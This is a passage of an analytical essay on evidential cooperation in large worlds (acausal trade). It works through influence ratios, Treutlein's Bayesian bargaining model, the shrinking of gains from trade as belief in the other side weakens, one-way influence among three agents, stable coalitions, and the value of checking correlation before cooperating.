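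Fragility might lower the influence ratio because of exact copies. However fragile correlation is, an exact copy of Alice in the same surroundings will do as she does, and will also want paperclips. Suppose one clipper in a thousand is such a copy. This adds about 0.001 to Alice's influence on clippers, which hardly matters if her influence is otherwise 0.2 on clippers and 0.1 on staplers. But if fragility reduces these figures to 0.0002 and 0.0001, the copies account for most of her influence on clippers, which is now about 0.0012. If the same holds for staplers, the influence ratio falls from 0.25 to about 0.007.

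The lunch example is less damaging than it looks because it compares Alice's earlier self with a stranger, whereas the ratio depends on her average influence over everyone who shares her values. If near-copies make up 1% of clippers and she has an influence of 0.1 on all the others, her average influence on clippers is only about 0.109. If her influence on staplers is also 0.1, and the corresponding figures for staplers are the same, the ratio is about 0.84. An agent with a widely held goal, such as reducing suffering, may share it with vast numbers of agents whose origins are unrelated to hers.

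Agents with a shared origin can also have different values. Suppose Buhler is right that Alice is correlated only with a small group of agents who share her background and reason as she does, but 60% of them want paperclips and 40% want staples. If she is equally correlated with all of them, the influence ratio within the group is 1, whatever the proportions are. Humans have a common origin, and people who reason alike about decision theory often want different things, as CLR observed. So a narrow group of counterparts is a problem for ECL only if, within that group, agents with the same values are more closely correlated with each other. Buhler could reply that agents must be so similar to be correlated that their values would hardly differ. Neither side has measured how similar they must be.

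If counterparts come from backgrounds like Alice's, their values should be easier for her to guess. She could look at what people around her want, which supports CLR's advice to concentrate on values held on Earth. This somewhat weakens Buhler's claim that the values of correlated agents with different goals are nearly unpredictable. He would reply that the few people whose decisions really match hers might not be typical of the people around her.

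### Replies based on an abstract commitment

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a guide to common objections, accepts that Alice may be correlated with only a narrow set of agents. It suggests that these agents' values could still be roughly representative of those of a larger set, such as all evolved civilisations and their digital descendants. Buhler rejects this assumption, which the guide raises as a possibility but does not argue for.

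Like Finnveden, the guide relies on a more abstract choice than the one between paperclips and staples. Agents choose whether to commit to doing their best, from then on, for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. The guide assumes that many agents would find this commitment natural, are able to make it, and are in reasonably similar situations when they consider it.

Such a commitment would raise the influence ratio. Only clippers face a choice between six staples and one paperclip, so Alice's choice there is probably better evidence about other clippers than about staplers. But the question of whether to commit to a compromise is much the same for clippers and staplers. Alice's answer to it might then be nearly as informative about staplers as about clippers, which would bring the ratio close to 1.

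A commenter on the guide calls this a major crux and finds it somewhat encouraging, but doubts that the commitment would work. Intending to help other values doesn't ensure that one's future self will do so. Suppose Alice makes the commitment today and gets the chance to make six staples next year. By then, she knows whether she made the commitment, so her choice gives her no new evidence about who else made it. Her choice does indicate how others will act in a situation like hers at that point. Those others are more likely to be clippers, and the ratio is low again when she has to give something up.

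She could try to bind herself by changing her own values, for example by spending time among people who care about staples. The commenter is wary of making an irreversible change because of such a difficult argument. The more specific her method is, the less her decision resembles the one distant agents face. Such nudges may also fall far short of a full commitment. An agent that could reliably bind its later choices would avoid much of this difficulty, so the guide's reply works better for such agents than for ordinary people.

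Another commenter worries that engaging in ECL could itself break the correlation. If Alice and another agent used to reason alike but only she has started to think about ECL, her decisions may no longer be evidence about the other agent's. She has to consider whether the other agent is reasoning as she is now. This leaves her fewer agents to trade with, but it reduces the number of both clippers and staplers. Clippers who have never considered ECL won't start making staples because she does. They count as dropouts like any others, and the dropouts on each side cancel out if both sides know roughly how many there are.

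The guide answers the objection that we know too little about distant agents to act on ECL by arguing that ignoring ECL doesn't avoid the uncertainty. If Alice's choices are evidence about what others do, they are still evidence when she pursues only her own goal. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats ignoring ECL as safe, but it doesn't tell Alice whose values to help. For now, the guide recommends broadly helpful actions that require little sacrifice, much as CLR does. These actions have high leverage and don't require her to guess a particular set of values. They could be worth taking at a ratio of 0.01, while an exchange like Finnveden's, with leverages of 6 and 1, would be far from worthwhile at that ratio.

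## How gains from trade shrink as belief in the other side weakens

The population condition determines whether any deal would benefit both clippers and staplers, but not how much they would gain, which could be very little. Treutlein's main model of ECL can be used to calculate each side's gains from its beliefs about how common the other side is.

### The Bayesian bargaining model

Treutlein models ECL as a game between n players, each a civilisation in its own part of the universe. Each player has a random type, which determines its values and what it can do for every other type. Players know only their own types. The model's central quantity is p(t′|t), the probability that a player of type t assigns to any other player being of type t′. If Alice is a clipper, p(stapler|clipper) is her probability that a randomly chosen other civilisation wants staples.

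Agents form all these beliefs by starting from a common prior over types, which everyone knows, and updating on their own type. A clipper may therefore think clippers are more common than a stapler thinks they are.

Two assumptions keep the model simple. Utilities are additively separable (sums of separate contributions from each player, as before). They are also anonymous, so a contribution depends only on the types involved and not on which civilisation has which type. A deal then only has to specify what each type does. If α_t′t is what one player of type t′ contributes to the goal of type t, a player of type t expects

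EU_t = α_tt + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′|t) α_t′t,

where the sum runs over all types, including t. The first term is the player's own contribution, and the rest is what it expects from the other n − 1 players.

With very many players, the first term hardly matters. A deal then benefits type t if

Σ p(t′|t) × (what type t gains from each t′ player) > p(t|t) × (what type t loses from each t player),

where the sum now covers only the other types. For a clipper, the help she expects from staplers must outweigh the paperclips she expects other clippers to give up. The population condition makes the same comparison, but weights each side by its numbers and by her influence on it. Here beliefs about types do that work, because the model compares a world in which everyone follows the deal with one in which nobody does.

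Treutlein uses Harsanyi and Selten's version of the Nash solution, which weights types by their prior probabilities, to choose among the deals that benefit every type. Harsanyi and Selten derived it in 1972 for two players who each have several possible types. Their derivation requires the usual axioms, that splitting a type changes nothing, and that if two priors lead to the same solution, any mixture of them does too. Treutlein expects the derivation to extend to his many-player model but does not prove it.

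### Square-root returns

Treutlein's main example has two types of agents, clippers and staplers, and resources have diminishing returns. Suppose each type has one unit of resources, and spending a share s of it on either good produces √s of that good. A clipper who moves a tenth of her resources from paperclips to staples then loses only 0.05 paperclips and makes 0.32 staples.

Let each type assign probability p to any other player being of the other type. If everyone makes x of their own good and y of the other, a clipper expects

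(1 − p)x + py

paperclips from each other player. Without a deal she expects 1 − p. Since x² + y² can't exceed 1, the best symmetric deal sets y/x equal to p/(1 − p), and the Nash solution picks this deal because the two types are in the same position. As a proportion of what each type would get without trade, the gain is

√(1 + (p/(1 − p))²) − 1.

| Belief in the other type | Resources each player gives to the other goal | Gain over no trade |
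|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Treutlein's formula gives the same gains, though he writes it in terms of a player's belief in its own type. He also finds that the gains fall roughly with the square of the belief in the other type. When p is small, the gain is about half of p².

Some deal exists in this example however small p is, because a clipper who has put everything into paperclips loses almost nothing by moving a small amount of resources to staples. Treutlein traces this idea to Robin Hanson's "marginal charity". The clipper's leverage is unlimited at first and falls as she gives more. If p is 1/4, she expects three clippers to follow the deal for every stapler, so giving is worthwhile only until her leverage falls to 3. If p is 1/10, giving is worthwhile only until it falls to 9. Weak belief therefore limits the deal to the few exchanges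 with very high leverage.

These figures assume many players. Treutlein also considers a smaller version of the example, with three players whose types are independent and equally likely. A clipper then expects two clippers, counting herself, and one stapler, and the best deal gives each type a gain of about 12% instead of 41%. This effect might persist even in a large universe. Treutlein points out that if there are about as many types as players, a player may expect only a handful of others of any given type. The player's own contribution is then no longer negligible, and the situation may be more like a game with few players.

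### The double decrease

Stuart Armstrong, whose work on trade between agents who never interact is the closest precursor of this model, called the quadratic fall a "double decrease". When p falls from 1/2 to 1/4, a clipper expects half as many staplers. Each stapler also makes fewer paperclips, 0.32 instead of 0.71, because staplers now expect fewer clippers to help them in return. The paperclips she expects from staplers therefore fall by more than three quarters, from 0.35 to 0.08 per player. (Clippers give up less too, but this makes up for only part of the difference.)

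The two types can't avoid this by agreeing to be generous regardless. If everyone split their resources equally between the goals when p was 1/4, a clipper would expect 0.71 paperclips from each player, compared with 0.75 without a deal. The equal split stops being worthwhile once p falls below about 0.29.

In Armstrong's original case, each agent is unsure whether the other exists. Suppose each assigns probability q to the other's existence, and raising the other's utility by u lowers an agent's own by u²/2. Each should increase u until the marginal loss, u, equals the expected marginal return, q. It then loses q²/2 and has probability q of receiving q, for an expected net gain of q² − q²/2 = q²/2. Halving q cuts this gain to a quarter, because each agent gives half as much and is half as likely to receive anything. This double decrease doesn't depend on the particular setup. *Acausal trade*,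 a post on the decision procedures such agents might use, also finds it when agents maximise a joint utility function in which each agent's goal counts only if that agent exists.

The gains from trade depend on how common each type thinks the other is, not just on whether one type is rare. In another of Treutlein's examples, all players, whatever their own type, believe that any other player is a clipper with probability 3/4. Without a deal, a clipper expects 0.75 paperclips from each other player and a stapler expects 0.25 staples. Under the Nash solution, a clipper expects about 0.92 paperclips and a stapler about 0.39 staples, which are gains of about 23% and 55%.

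A clipper's belief in staplers is 1/4 here, as it was when she gained only 5.4%. She gains more because staplers now think that most players are clippers, so they are willing to put about 85% of their resources into paperclips in return for 15% of the clippers' resources. The staplers do well even though they are rare and their goal receives a smaller share of all resources than it would without the deal. The deal avoids most of the diminishing returns by spreading those resources over every world instead of concentrating them in a quarter of the worlds.

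### Logarithmic returns and "Paretotopia"

The double decrease depends on how quickly returns diminish. In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) considers a future in which AI greatly expands productive capacity. He assumes for illustration that utility grows with the logarithm of resources and that two parties start with equal shares. If total resources grow by half and one party takes 90% of them, the other is worse off than at the start. If they grow a thousandfold, even a party left with 10% is far better off than at the start, and taking everything is only slightly better than having a reasonable share. Drexler concludes that trying to take everything would not be worth the risk of conflict. He calls the outcomes in which all parties gain enormously "Paretotopia".

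Drexler's parties share one pool of resources and could fight over it, which players in ECL can't do. Treutlein borrows only the shape of the returns. Each player in his version has r units of resources, and spending a units on a goal is worth log a. The best symmetric deal now gives the other goal a share p of each player's resources. At a belief of 1/4, players give away 25% of their resources instead of the 10% they gave with square-root returns. The following gains come from Treutlein's formulas:

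| Belief in the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic, r = 100 | Logarithmic, r = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

As belief in the other type falls from 1/2 to 1/10, the gain shrinks by a factor of nearly 70 with square-root returns, but only by a factor of 10 with logarithmic returns and a billion units. With logarithmic returns, a quarter of a billion units is worth 93% as much to a goal as the full billion, so staplers who give clippers a smaller share of their resources still give them nearly as much value. The gain shrinks mainly because a clipper expects fewer staplers. Treutlein describes the fall in this case as approximately linear.

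With fewer resources, more of the double decrease remains. Trade also stops altogether once p is below 1/r. This is because the model has every player leave at least one unit for each goal, so leverage no longer starts out unlimited but at about r. If r is 100, players who think the other type makes up less than 1% of the population pursue only their own goals.

The columns are best read downwards, because how steeply the gains fall is more informative than their size. Under logarithmic returns, the size of a percentage gain depends on the amount of resources at which we set a goal's value to zero, which is one unit in this model. The gains fall differently if returns don't diminish. If every player can make six units of the other type's good by giving up one of its own, at any scale, each type can gain 500% at a belief of 1/2 and 100% at 1/4, but there is no deal below 1/7.

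So the value of cooperating with a type one believes to be rare depends heavily on what people want. Logarithmic utility is a common assumption about how much a person benefits from more wealth. It fits less well for an altruist who cares about the number of happy lives, since the second billion lives may matter to her as much as the first. But even her returns could diminish within each world if the most effective ways of helping run out.

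### Treating doubt about similarity as doubt about types

So far, players have been unsure only of one another's types, but they may also doubt whether others reason as they do. Treutlein argues that the model can handle this doubt without additions. Players whose choices are independent of Alice's make no difference when she compares her options, as was the case when she doubted her own influence. Her comparison then depends on the probability that another player is of type t′, multiplied by the probability that a player of that type is a cooperator, meaning that it shares her decision procedure.

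These products no longer add up to 1, but they can be rescaled to do so. Treutlein shows that the rescaled weights also come from a common prior, which is the original prior restricted to pairs of cooperators. With many players, doubting that a stapler is similar enough to cooperate is therefore equivalent to thinking that staplers are less common.

Suppose Alice thinks that half of the other players are staplers, and that 30% of clippers and 10% of staplers are correlated with her. Then 15% of all the other players are correlated clippers and 5% are correlated staplers. Staplers make up only a quarter of the players correlated with her, so her belief of 1/2 has the same effect as a belief of 1/4. If staplers are in the same position, the gain with square-root returns falls from 41% to 5.4%. The result would be the same if only 3% of clippers and 1% of staplers were correlated with her, since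 only the ratio matters.

What the rescaling preserves, however, is the ranking of the options and not the size of the gain relative to everything that happens. The 5.4% is a proportion of the paperclips that correlated clippers would make without a deal. Alice also expects paperclips from the 70% of clippers who aren't correlated with her, and they will make those whatever she does. As a proportion of all the paperclips she expects, the gain is only 1.6%, and with similarities of 3% and 1% it is 0.16%. The larger figure is the relevant one when she is deciding what to do, because it concerns only the outcomes on which her choice bears. The smaller ones indicate how much better the universe would be by her lights. (Even 0.16% could be a vast number of paperclips.)

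This also lets us quantify DiGiovanni's worry that agents are mostly correlated with those who share their values. If clippers and staplers are equally common but each is ten times as likely to be correlated with its own kind, a belief of 1/2 has the same effect as a belief of 1/11. Each type then gains about 0.5% with square-root returns, or about 8% with logarithmic returns and a billion units. The same lopsided correlation could therefore make the gains from cooperation negligible for some values and worthwhile for others.

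The argument is limited because Treutlein models partial similarity as a chance of complete similarity and puts all the cooperators in one pool. He concedes that treating everyone outside the pool as independent isn't entirely realistic. He also leaves out doubt about which deal the cooperators will pick. A stapler who shares Alice's decision theory but settles on different terms doesn't fit neatly inside or outside the pool.

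### What the common prior hides

A clipper's gains depend on how much staplers will give, which depends on what staplers believe about clippers. The common prior lets her infer their beliefs from her own. For example, if the prior makes the two types equally likely and she assigns probability 1/4 to another player being a stapler, then staplers must assign 1/4 to another player being a clipper. Without a common prior, she can't make this inference. In the examples above, a clipper who assigned 1/4 gained 5.4% or 23%, depending on what staplers believed.

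The prior also supplies the weights in the Nash solution. When everyone agreed that three quarters of players were clippers, weighting by those probabilities gave clippers a gain of 23% and staplers a gain of 55%. Equal weights would have given them about 17% and 92%. Players with different priors have no agreed weights, so they could choose different terms even if both sides use the Nash solution and know each other's beliefs.

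Different priors can also make the gains players expect differ more from those they get. In a large population with a common prior and two types, clippers can't think staplers are more common than staplers themselves think they are. Without a common prior, each type might believe that the other makes up 90% of the population. With square-root returns, both would expect to gain about 800% by devoting nearly all their resources to each other's goals. If the types are in fact equally common, each gains only about 10%.

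The opposite mistake has the same result. If each type believes that it makes up 90% of the population, both expect a gain of 0.6% and give each other very little. Again, they actually gain about 10%, when they could have gained 41%. (These calculations extend Treutlein's example and are not his.) Neither mistake leaves anyone worse off than without a deal, but that is partly because the types are equally common and both make the same mistake.

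Treutlein calls the common prior a good starting point, but writes that relaxing it might reduce the gains further or "completely break the analysis". For future work, he suggests giving each player a separate probability distribution over types, which Harsanyi considered in 1967. He also suggests weakening the assumption that everyone knows the setup, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Each player would then only have to think it sufficiently probable that the others understand the setup and that they think the same of everyone else. With either approach, a clipper would still need a way to estimate what staplers believe before she could tell how much they stand to gain.

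## Three agents whose influence runs one way round a circle

If Alice has influence on Bob but he has none on her, no deal between them is possible, whatever their leverages. Three agents can cooperate even if influence runs only one way between each pair.

### Whom Alice should pay

In a game from Finnveden, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to give one of the others $3, or pay $2 to give them $3 each. Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob has 0.5 on Carol, and Carol has 0.5 on Alice. Nobody has any influence in the opposite direction. If Alice and Bob tried to pay each other, Alice would expect to gain 50 cents, but Bob would expect to lose his dollar because his payment is no evidence that Alice pays. The same problem rules out a deal between either of the other pairs.

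Alice has reason to pay Carol, who has influence on her, rather than Bob, whom she influences. If Alice pays Carol, this is evidence that Bob likewise pays the agent who has influence on him, which is Alice. If she pays Bob instead, this is evidence that Bob pays the agent he influences, which is Carol, and Alice gets nothing from that.

| Alice's choice | What it makes Bob more likely to do | Alice's expected gain |
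|---|---|---|
| Pay Bob | Pay Carol | −$1.00 |
| Pay Carol | Pay Alice | $0.50 |
| Pay both | Pay both | −$0.50 |

Bob and Carol are in the same position, so each expects to gain 50 cents by paying the agent who perceives influence on them. If all three pay, each ends up $2 better off.

Finnveden thinks this generalises. Adapting a remark by Joe Carlsmith, he suggests that Alice should act the way she wants the people she can influence to act. She wants Bob to help people who think they can influence him, because she is one of them. So she should help people who think they can influence her. A similar rule applies if agents are unsure who exists. Alice should favour agents who think she is likely to exist, because they care most about what she does, rather than agents she thinks are likely to exist.

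### The condition for a circle

The condition for two agents extends to three, though Finnveden does not write out this version. Let l_A, l_B and l_C be what each agent gives up by following the deal, and g_A, g_B and g_C what each receives. Alice receives her benefit from Bob, Bob receives his from Carol, and Carol receives hers from Alice. They expect to gain if

c_AB·g_A > l_A, c_BC·g_B > l_B and c_CA·g_C > l_C.

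Multiplying the three inequalities and rearranging gives

c_AB × c_BC × c_CA × (g_C / l_A) × (g_A / l_B) × (g_B / l_C) > 1.

The last three factors are the leverages of Alice, Bob and Carol, each for the agent they help. In the game above, the product is 0.125 × 27, or about 3.4.

Every deal of this kind must satisfy the condition. If at least two of the agents can scale their parts up or down, the condition also guarantees that suitable terms exist. With two agents, only one had to be able to do this, because there was one rate of exchange to set rather than the two here.

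Suppose Carol's influence on Alice is only 0.2. If everyone must pay exactly $1, Carol expects to lose 40 cents and the deal fails. But the product is still 1.35, so other terms can work. If Alice pays $1, Bob pays 75 cents and Carol pays 55 cents, they expect to gain about 13, 8 and 5 cents respectively. Carol pays least because she has the least influence, just as Alice got better terms from Bob when she was doubtful.

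A longer circle isn't harder to sustain in itself. If all agents have the same influence and leverage, the condition holds whenever influence times leverage exceeds 1, however many agents there are. But the circle must close. If Carol had no influence on Alice, she would have no reason to help Bob. Bob would then gain nothing by helping Alice, so he wouldn't, and Alice wouldn't help Carol. Finnveden's only exception is an infinite line of agents, which has no last member. He notes that Oesterheld found much the same pattern for who can benefit whom: an agent may help someone who can never help it in return, if the agents form a circle or an infinite line.

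Finnveden compares this to a market where people can borrow freely but must repay their debts before they leave. They don't have to buy from the person they sell to, but anyone who trades must both buy and sell. Alice's having influence on Bob is like her wanting his goods. It makes what he does more valuable to her, which gives him more bargaining power.

The same reasoning applies to three large populations, where we divide the product of the three influences round the circle by the product of the populations' influences on their own kind. If each population has half as much influence on the next as on itself, this ratio is 1/8, so the product of the leverages must exceed 8. If the leverages are equal, each must exceed 2, as with two populations.

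### How influence can run one way

Influence can't run only one way round a circle if the agents share one probability distribution over everyone's choices. Alice's and Bob's influences on each other then depend on the same covariance. If Bob has no influence on Alice, that covariance is zero, so Alice has no influence on Bob either.

Agents with the same information and the same priors can't come close to a one-way circle. The ratio of Alice's influence on Bob to his influence on her is the variance of his choice divided by the variance of hers. If we multiply the three ratios round the circle, the variances cancel and the result is 1. So if Alice has ten times as much influence on Bob as he has on her, and Bob has ten times as much on Carol as she has on him, then Carol has only a hundredth as much influence on Alice as Alice has on her. (This calculation is not Finnveden's.)

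Finnveden's example relies on different information. Alice, Bob and Carol sit in a circle facing inwards, with Bob on Alice's left and Carol on her right. Each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right, but first learns whether that person has paid. Since someone must go first, one randomly chosen player gets a made-up report, which is equally likely to be "paid" or "didn't pay".

Suppose all three initially think their choices are fairly correlated. Once Alice has learned what Carol chose, her own choice gives her little more evidence about Carol's, so she has little influence on Carol. She hasn't seen Bob's choice, so she still has substantial influence on him, although she may have learned something from Carol's choice about what he will do. Carol chose without knowing what Alice would do, so Carol has influence on Alice.

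Alice's report had a one in three chance of being the made-up one, a chance that would be smaller in a larger circle, and this leaves her with some influence on Carol. This influence doesn't matter to Alice's decision, because Carol pays Bob. Alice should pay if her influence on Bob is above 0.1.

Bob will see what Alice does, which complicates her decision. If she doesn't do the same as Carol, he will see a different report from the one she saw, which makes his situation less like hers and may reduce her influence on him. Finnveden thinks she should probably pay anyway. Whichever report she sees, she can argue that her paying is evidence that the person on her left pays.

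With only two agents, an observation like this could end cooperation. If Bob sees Alice's choice before making his own, he has no influence on her and EDT gives him no reason to pay. A draft of CLR's post on cooperation heuristics similarly suggests that when people on Earth can check whether others are reciprocating, this may break the correlation with them. In the circle, each player observes one neighbour but relies on the other, so cooperation can continue.

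Different priors could produce one-way influence even if no agent has observed anything. Finnveden points out that agents might rely on different heuristics and intuitions to judge their influence. In that case, it isn't clear why their estimates should match.

### The assumption that nobody predicts anyone

Finnveden's advice to help agents who have influence on you depends on what he calls the "no prediction" assumption. Under this assumption, Alice thinks that nothing Bob can observe before he chooses is more likely if she takes one action than if she takes another. This rules out Bob seeing her choice, predicting it, or finding any other clue to it. Finnveden also assumes that the agents' choices are correlated only because they think they may be following similar procedures.

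The game with observed neighbours violates this assumption, as Finnveden acknowledges. In the circle game, he stipulates the influences and says their origin doesn't matter for his purposes. His general argument therefore doesn't strictly cover his main example of how one-way influence arises, although the advice is the same in both games.

Without the assumption, the advice can be wrong. Suppose Bob can predict Alice perfectly and has committed to paying her if and only if she pays him. She then gains $2 by paying Bob, compared with an expected 50 cents from paying Carol in the original game. So she should help the agent she has influence on, even if he has no influence on her. Finnveden doesn't discuss this example, but he suspects that his conclusions would need many more caveats if agents could predict one another.

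### When two agents leave out the third

In the circle game, no two agents could do better by leaving out the third, because no deal between just two of them would benefit both. Finnveden describes another game in which two agents can do better by leaving out the third. Alice has a button that takes $1 each from herself and Carol and gives Bob $3. Bob has a button that takes $1 each from himself and Carol and gives Alice $3. Carol has a button that takes $1 from herself and gives $1 each to Alice and Bob. They can also send each other money, dollar for dollar.

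| Who presses their button | Alice | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Alice and Bob | $2 | $2 | −$2 | $2 |
| All three | $3 | $3 | −$3 | $3 |

Alice and Bob can get $2 each without Carol, so they won't accept less from a three-way deal. Carol won't accept a loss, since she would rather nobody cooperated. Satisfying all three would take $4, but they can produce only $3.

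They could still all do better than if nobody cooperated, for example by sharing the $3 equally. Finnveden's proposed procedure recommends this kind of deal. But Alice can reason that if she cooperates with Bob and ignores Carol, Bob will probably do the same, which is all she wants. Finnveden thinks this outcome is more likely, unless the players have some wider reason to treat one another fairly.

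Carol might then try to limit her losses. If she expects Alice and Bob to cooperate whatever she does, she could press her button as evidence that they will compensate her. If they each sent her 75 cents, they would have $2.25 each and she would lose $1.50 instead of $2. Finnveden isn't sure Carol could reasonably believe this, and doesn't know how to build it into a general procedure.

It would also require a lot of influence. Pressing the button costs Carol $1 and brings her $1.50 if the others compensate her, so her influence on them must be above two thirds. Alice and Bob each pay 75 cents for a benefit of $1, so their influence on Carol must be above 0.75. If all the influences are equal, they must be above about 0.71 for any payment to be acceptable to everyone. At 0.5, Alice and Bob would still cooperate with each other, but Carol could not reduce her loss.

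### Whether a stable division exists

Treutlein considers when such groups would break away. A division of the gains is stable if no group's members could all do better by dealing only with each other. Game theorists call the set of stable divisions the core. For simplicity, he assumes that everyone knows everyone's payoffs.

The Nash solution may not be stable. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 each if nobody cooperates. Two of them can get 5 each by cooperating with each other. They can also do a lot for the third player, who can do little for them. The Nash solution gives the pair about 4.33 each and the third player 5.67, so the pair would do better by cooperating only with each other. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also unstable here, but giving 5 to each of the pair and 3 to the third player is stable.

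Treutlein proves that some stable division always exists if payoffs are sums of separate contributions. This result depends on what a group expects from the players it leaves out. He assumes that the group allows for the worst those players might do as part of any efficient deal, but not for threats that would hurt everyone.

If a group instead expects the players it leaves out not to cooperate at all, there may be no stable division. In another of Treutlein's examples, two players get 5 each without cooperation and a third gets 15, because it benefits when the other two pursue their separate goals. If the pair pursue a shared goal, they get 8 each and the third player gets only 5. The pair won't accept less than 8 each, and the third player won't accept less than the 15 it would get if nobody cooperated, so no outcome satisfies all three.

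The three-button game has the same problem if Carol expects Alice and Bob not to cooperate without her, because she then refuses any loss while they insist on at least $2 each. If she expects them to cooperate anyway, she should accept any loss smaller than $2. The division in which she loses $1.50 is therefore stable by Treutlein's standard, even though she would have been better off if nobody had cooperated.

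Treutlein regards this as a strong argument against using the outcome without cooperation as the disagreement point. He suggests instead using the best that each player could get alone if the others made whatever efficient deals were worst for that player. There is then always a stable division that gives everyone at least this much, but the Nash solution won't necessarily select it. In the example where the pair could get 5 each, the new disagreement point is still 3 for everyone, so the Nash solution is unchanged and still unstable (this check is not Treutlein's). He leaves open how agents should choose a stable division, and whether one exists when payoffs are not sums of separate contributions.

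### Trade among strongly correlated agents

In Treutlein's analysis, groups break away because of what their members can do for one another, not because of differences in correlation. Such differences could also cause groups to break away, but what follows is an inference from the models, not a published result.

Suppose Alice and Bob have an influence of 0.9 on each other, and Carol and each of them have an influence of 0.3 on each other. Each of the three has $1 to give away and can divide it between the other two. Every dollar given is worth $3 to its recipient. If Alice and Bob give everything to each other, each expects to gain 0.9 × $3 − $1 = $1.70.

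To include Carol, Alice and Bob would have to give her some of the money they could have given each other. If Bob sends a dollar to Carol instead of Alice, Alice's expected gain falls by $2.70. The dollar is worth 90 cents in expectation to Carol, so she will give at most 90 cents in return, which is worth 81 cents in expectation to them. They should include her only if each dollar she gives is worth more than $10 to them.

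Alice and Bob leave Carol out because they have only $1 each. A circle in which Alice pays Bob, Bob pays Carol and Carol pays Alice would satisfy the condition for a deal, since 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 27 is about 2.2. All three could do better in this circle than with no cooperation, but Alice and Bob gain more by trading only with each other.

CLR argues that including more value systems isn't always better, because each additional one leaves less attention for the others. It expects some agents to form clusters around priorities that several value systems share. These clusters could exclude outsiders in much the same way as clusters based on strong correlation.

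If Alice leaves out weakly correlated agents, this may be evidence that others will leave her out, but that gives her only a weak reason to include Carol. The agents with most reason to exclude Alice are only weakly correlated with her, so her choice is only weak evidence of theirs.

In large populations, agents like Carol are at a disadvantage only if they are much more correlated with one another than with the other two populations. If they are weakly correlated with everyone, they also have less to lose by cooperating, so they will accept worse terms.

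The effect on ECL also depends on whether strongly correlated agents have different values. If DiGiovanni is right that they mostly don't, they will have little to trade with each other. CLR's draft leaves open whether the overwhelming majority of agents who decide alike also share values. If many don't, small groups of strongly correlated agents could trade on very good terms, while agents outside these groups would have to look for partners who usually had better offers.

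## Agents who can first find out how correlated they are

So far, the agents have had to act on their existing estimates of their influence. But they could first check some of the facts they are unsure about, such as whether Bob's reasoning resembles Alice's. Checking can make a deal possible even when their average estimates rule one out, though some facts are more useful to check than others, and there are a few that the agents do better not to check.

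### A doubt that both agents share

Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $1.50. They agree that their influence on each other is the same in both directions and is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Their average influence is 0.5, so each expects to lose 25 cents from a deal in which both pay (0.5 × $1.50 − $1).

Now suppose each can spend 5 cents to find out which figure is right. If it is 0.9, paying gains each of them 0.9 × $1.50 − $1, or 35 cents. If it is 0.1, they keep their money. Finding out and paying only at 0.9 is therefore worth 17.5 cents before the cost of the evidence and 12.5 cents after it. When Alice couldn't learn her influence before choosing, only its average mattered to her, but now she also benefits from the spread between the two figures.

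Finnveden analyses a similar case using the $1-for-$3 dilemma, in which paying is worthwhile if influence is above one third. Alice and Bob have an influence of 0.5 if some fact is true and 0.1 if it is false. Finding out, and paying only if the fact is true, is better than doing nothing if the evidence costs less than 50 cents times the probability that the fact is true. It is better than paying regardless if the evidence costs less than 70 cents times the probability that the fact is false. So unless they are already certain whether the fact is true, they should investigate if the evidence is cheap enough. If both possible influences were above one third, the evidence couldn't change what they do, so they shouldn't spend anything on it.

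These comparisons assume that Alice's decision to investigate is as good evidence about Bob's as her decision to pay would be.

### Three agents with buttons

What to investigate is less obvious when each agent's influence depends on a different fact. In the circle game, Alice pays $1 to give Carol $3 because this is evidence that Bob pays Alice, and each agent's influence on the next is 0.5. Finnveden adds three buttons, which any agent can press for 10 cents each. One reveals whether Alice's influence on Bob is 1 (total) or 0 (absent), and the others reveal the same for Bob's influence on Carol and Carol's on Alice. Each influence is equally likely to be either, independently of the others. The agents commit in advance to a policy for which buttons to press and whom to pay after each result.

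| Alice's policy | Button | Expected payment | Expected benefit from Bob | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Carol regardless | None | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay Carol only if Alice has influence on Bob | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Pay Carol only if Carol has influence on Alice | $0.10 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Alice's influence on Bob is her only reason for paying, but checking for it first leaves her worse off if Bob follows the same policy. He then checks his influence on Carol and pays Alice only if he has some. Even when Alice does influence Bob, there is a 50% chance that he finds he has no influence on Carol and keeps his money. The policy therefore halves both what Alice pays and her expected return. Because the expected return was larger than the payment, she loses more than she saves.

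If Alice instead checks whether Carol influences her, the corresponding policy for Bob is to check whether Alice influences him. Bob then keeps his money only when Alice's choice makes no difference to his, so she saves half of her payments without losing any of the benefit she expected from her influence on him. She has no reason to want Bob's help to depend on his influence over somebody else.

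The same reasoning applies to two agents if their influences depend on separate facts. Suppose that, in the $1-for-$1.50 game, Alice's influence on Bob and his on her are each either 1 or 0, independently and with equal probability, and that pressing a button costs 10 cents. (This version is not Finnveden's.) Paying regardless loses 25 cents on average. If each agent pays only when their own influence is 1, the average loss is 22.5 cents, but if each pays only when the other's influence is 1, the average gain is 15 cents. In the earlier example, one fact determined both influences, so by checking her own influence Alice also learned Bob's. The two influences can differ only if the agents have different priors or different information.

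Finnveden offers two interpretations of the buttons. In the first, Alice is confident about which ways of reasoning her decision is correlated with but unsure how Bob reasons, and a button could represent ordinary information about his reasoning. In the second, she knows all she will ever know about how Bob reasons but is unsure what it implies for the correlation, and a button would reveal what she would conclude after more thought. The arithmetic is the same in both, but standard probability theory handles the second kind of uncertainty badly because it assumes that people have already worked out everything that follows from what they know. If her uncertainty is about philosophy rather than logic, there may be no formal theory of it.

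### Which questions are worth asking

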